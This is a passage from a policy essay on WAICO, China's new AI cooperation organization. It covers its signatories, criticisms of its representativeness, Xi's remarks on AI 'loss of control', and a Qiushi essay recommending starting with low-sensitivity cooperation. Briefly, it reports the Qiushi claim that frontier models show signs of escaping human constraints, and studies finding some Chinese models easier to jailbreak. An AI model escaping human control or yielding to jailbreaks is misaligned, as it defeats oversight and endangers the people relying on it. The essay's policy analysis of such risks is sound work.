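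The planned cooperation centres also fit Blablová's description. According to Graylin and colleagues, China is to set them up with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, two existing organizations with members that haven't joined WAICO, such as Nigeria, Egypt and Thailand.

The organization could still be useful because a permanent secretariat would track what China has promised and delivered, which is hard to do when each country negotiates separately. Members could also compare offers. If Kenya learned that Pakistan had received computing time along with its training courses, it could ask for the same. China may prefer separate deals for that reason, and nothing it has announced obliges it to stop making them.

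Blablová also thinks China could gain a good deal from an organization that does little: a wider circle of partners, a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN, and new openings for Chinese AI products. A ceremony in Shanghai every July might therefore be worth the expense to Beijing even if it did nothing for a clinic in Lesotho.

China and Russia have both ratified the agreement since the Brookings group met, which is some evidence, though not much, against the charge of optics. A government that only wanted publicity in Shanghai could have skipped ratification, but a ratified treaty can still create an idle organization. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies haven't been especially successful. She finds this offer more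 attractive than most, but wants a broader range of countries to sign up before she says it has real traction.

One of the Brookings criticisms looks wrong, or at least badly worded. Speakers said that WAICO had no Western participants and "few African participants", and that its signatories were concentrated among large emerging economies. Ten of the 29 original signatories (34%) were African, while African countries make up 28% of the UN's members. Only Asia had more signatories. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed eight days after the dialogue. The signatories also included Laos and Lesotho, which are not large emerging economies.

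The speakers may have been thinking of the rank of the people Africa sent rather than the number of countries, since their remark begins with the small number of "high-level" signatories. They could also have been comparing the ten African signatories with the whole continent, since more than four-fifths of Africa's 54 countries had not signed. Thirteen African countries are now known to be founders, but about three-quarters of the continent's countries are still outside, including Nigeria, the most populous. WAICO can't yet claim to represent Africa, although it can fairly claim strong African representation among its members.

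### Severe risks and the essay in Qiushi

The agreement commits WAICO to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but "safe" could mean, for example, that a chatbot does not insult the government, that a medical model does not recommend the wrong dose, or that an advanced system cannot escape human control. Wang's three purposes include none of these. TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO* (2026) reports that the Brazilian government's account does mention cooperation on the risks that come with AI's advance, but the account does not name those risks.

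Xi was more specific when he opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, found that the speech contained his first known reference to "loss of control" over AI in particular, after a warning in January about future technologies in general. He also distinguished "inherent" risks of AI from "secondary" ones, which Arcesati takes as a possible sign of concern about flaws in model design. According to Graylin and colleagues, a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

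Arcesati is cautious about what Xi meant. Chinese officials have used "controllable" to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. In a party journal essay published the day before the speech, human control included preserving people's judgment in an age of AI. This concern is serious but differs from the fear that a superhuman system might pursue its own goals.

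China's regulations do not yet match the speech. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, writes in DigiChina that China still emphasizes the safety of applications and puts only modest requirements on the underlying models. When Chinese models were well behind, officials saw little need to worry about their most extreme abilities. Lu thinks the tone has changed partly because the models have been catching up and partly because officials want to be credible abroad. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

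Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese labs' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Participants in the Brookings dialogue disagreed about whether Chinese officials would need to see evidence of human-level AI before taking catastrophic risk seriously, or whether recent American actions and new models had already begun to change their minds.

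The essay in Qiushi appeared on 16 November, ten days after China ratified the WAICO agreement. Its author, who signs as Qing Yuan, writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. The term usually means AI improving itself, or building its successors, faster and faster. Some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*), but the warning about human survival is clear in either translation.

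Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's sentence on human extinction the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. As jacquesthibs notes, however, some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay does not call for slowing AI development. The sentence is part of a long list of dangers that also includes faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that misjudge a situation. Still, the editors of the party's main theory journal would have included it deliberately.

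The essay's recommendations matter more for WAICO than its warnings. Because rival camps can't agree on everything soon, it recommends that they start with easier, less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services. The same paragraph names the UN and WAICO as platforms for cooperation. If WAICO follows this advice, it will begin with these subjects and address loss of control over AI later.

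The argument for this order is that trust has to come first. According to the essay, mistrust between the major powers is holding up work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Officials who have shared flood warnings for three years know whom to call, and may find it easier to share a report about a dangerous model. Most WAICO members are also limited in what they could do about loss of control, since few train frontier models and none of the American companies that do is based in a member state. Agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover far more of the danger. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", though China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

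But the essay's timetable conflicts with its own warning that the technology changes faster than governments can respond, and that they tend to address risks only after those have spread. A body that spends its first years on uncontroversial projects would respond late to anything that happens during that time. Members are also more exposed than their lack of frontier labs suggests, because many are likely to run Chinese models. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones.

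She therefore thinks WAICO could usefully encourage stricter safety tests. Its members could, for instance, agree that their ministries will use only models whose developers publish the results of a common set of tests. This would not need a treaty on superintelligence, and it would give Moonshot or Alibaba a commercial reason to improve safety. Graylin heard unprompted support in Shanghai for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. His contacts thought it might be linked to the UN, but they did not see it as a task for WAICO.

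The essay contains another idea that would suit WAICO, a shared procedure for reporting flaws in AI models. It reports that flaws in widely used open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and that conflicting reporting rules delayed the response. The procedure would be fairly simple. A ministry that discovers a flaw would tell the secretariat, which would warn the developer and then every other member using the model. This might not prevent the worst disasters, but officials would learn to pass on bad news quickly, as they would need to in a worse emergency. China has not proposed such a system for WAICO.

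### Whether members can influence the rules

Most developing countries had little influence over AI before WAICO. Qiushi cites World Bank figures that put 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of AI venture capital in a few developed countries. The essay argues that other governments therefore have to adapt to an agenda and standards set by someone else. The commentary in Guangming Daily says WAICO will give them an institutional channel into AI governance.

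WAICO could give Global South countries a right to speak or a right to decide. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) describes the weaker role, in which WAICO strengthens the Global South's part in "discussions on digital governance". The agreement's promise of sovereign equality sounds stronger, but its significance depends on the unpublished voting rule. Joining early helps because later members will have to accept the founders' first choices.

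Brazil has given the fullest reasons for joining. According to the government, as reported by TeleSíntese, WAICO will match members' supply of AI with demand, support training, coordinate national strategies and spread good practice. It will also encourage joint research, including open-source projects, and work with other international bodies, above all in the UN system. Most of these activities concern getting and using technology. Coordinating strategies comes closest to making rules, and the list does not mention binding ones. Farinelli (2026) quotes a note in which the foreign ministry stresses beneficial, ethical and people-centred uses of AI. The article's headline, *Brasil adere a iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, describes the organization as an initiative for "regulation", which goes further than anything in the government's list.

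Brazil also presented joining as a way to keep its options open. Its government has argued in several forums that the country should not depend on a single technological model, whether Chinese or Western, and will talk to any initiative that helps it build digital sovereignty, according to *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026), published by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. The government described ratification as a possible later step, so Brazil can see what WAICO offers before committing.

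Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at Brazil's Federal University of ABC, told Xinhua that this independence would require a national strategy and computing infrastructure inside Brazil, as well as a closer alliance with China. Without the infrastructure, he said, universities and the government would keep paying foreign technology companies to process their data. Ettore Arpini, the Brazilian founder of an organization called Plures, told Xinhua that Brazil could gain influence by keeping ties with both Chinese and Western initiatives.

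Indonesia, Russia and Kazakhstan have also talked mostly about technology and trade. Kazakhstan's offer to host the first meeting suggests that it also wants a visible part in running the organization. A host can influence the agenda. None of these governments has named a rule it wants WAICO to adopt or block.

Governments seldom explain why they did not sign a treaty, so the motives of those outside WAICO are harder to establish. But among the non-signatories, India's prime minister asked Washington for access to frontier models, and an Emirati official asked for a say in American controls. The Emirati demand was more ambitious, because a country with a say could object before an order like the one in June was issued. The United Arab Emirates belongs to Pax Silica, so WAICO's members are not the only countries that want to help write the rules. Egypt and Thailand have joined neither group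 and may just be waiting to see what either one delivers.

Even if WAICO never adopts a rule, Chinese rules could reach its members through products. Blablová expects norms and standards to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. For example, a health ministry that builds its patient service on Qwen might train its staff on that system, base its purchasing rules on the tests Alibaba publishes, and ask local suppliers to meet the same conditions. After a few years, the country would have something like a Chinese standard, though its parliament never debated one. American companies gain influence in the same way when a ministry builds on ChatGPT. A government with skilled engineers can notice this and change course, which is another reason training matters so much to the smaller members.

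Rules for AI agents may be WAICO's first real test, because few countries have settled theirs. Samm Sacks writes in DigiChina that people at the Shanghai conference asked whether agents from different countries would be able to work together and whether an agent should have legal liability. The same week, China's internet regulator published an initiative on governing agents, with a section on respecting "diverse governance models". The Brookings participants thought countries might split over standards for agents. If the United States and China adopt different standards, WAICO members will have to decide which agents can book a shipment or file a tax return in their systems. A group of 38 countries would have some bargaining power with Chinese developers on details such as how an agent proves who sent it.

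WAICO members would have much less freedom on subjects that Beijing considers its own than on others. Xi said in July that AI should not erode the cultural uniqueness of other nations. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina compares this statement with the case of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, traditional characters and minority languages to reduce its dependence on Chinese models and training data. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project. Beijing would probably resist a WAICO member that wanted its chatbot to describe Taiwan as a country, but is unlikely to resist one that wanted a model in Hausa or Quechua.
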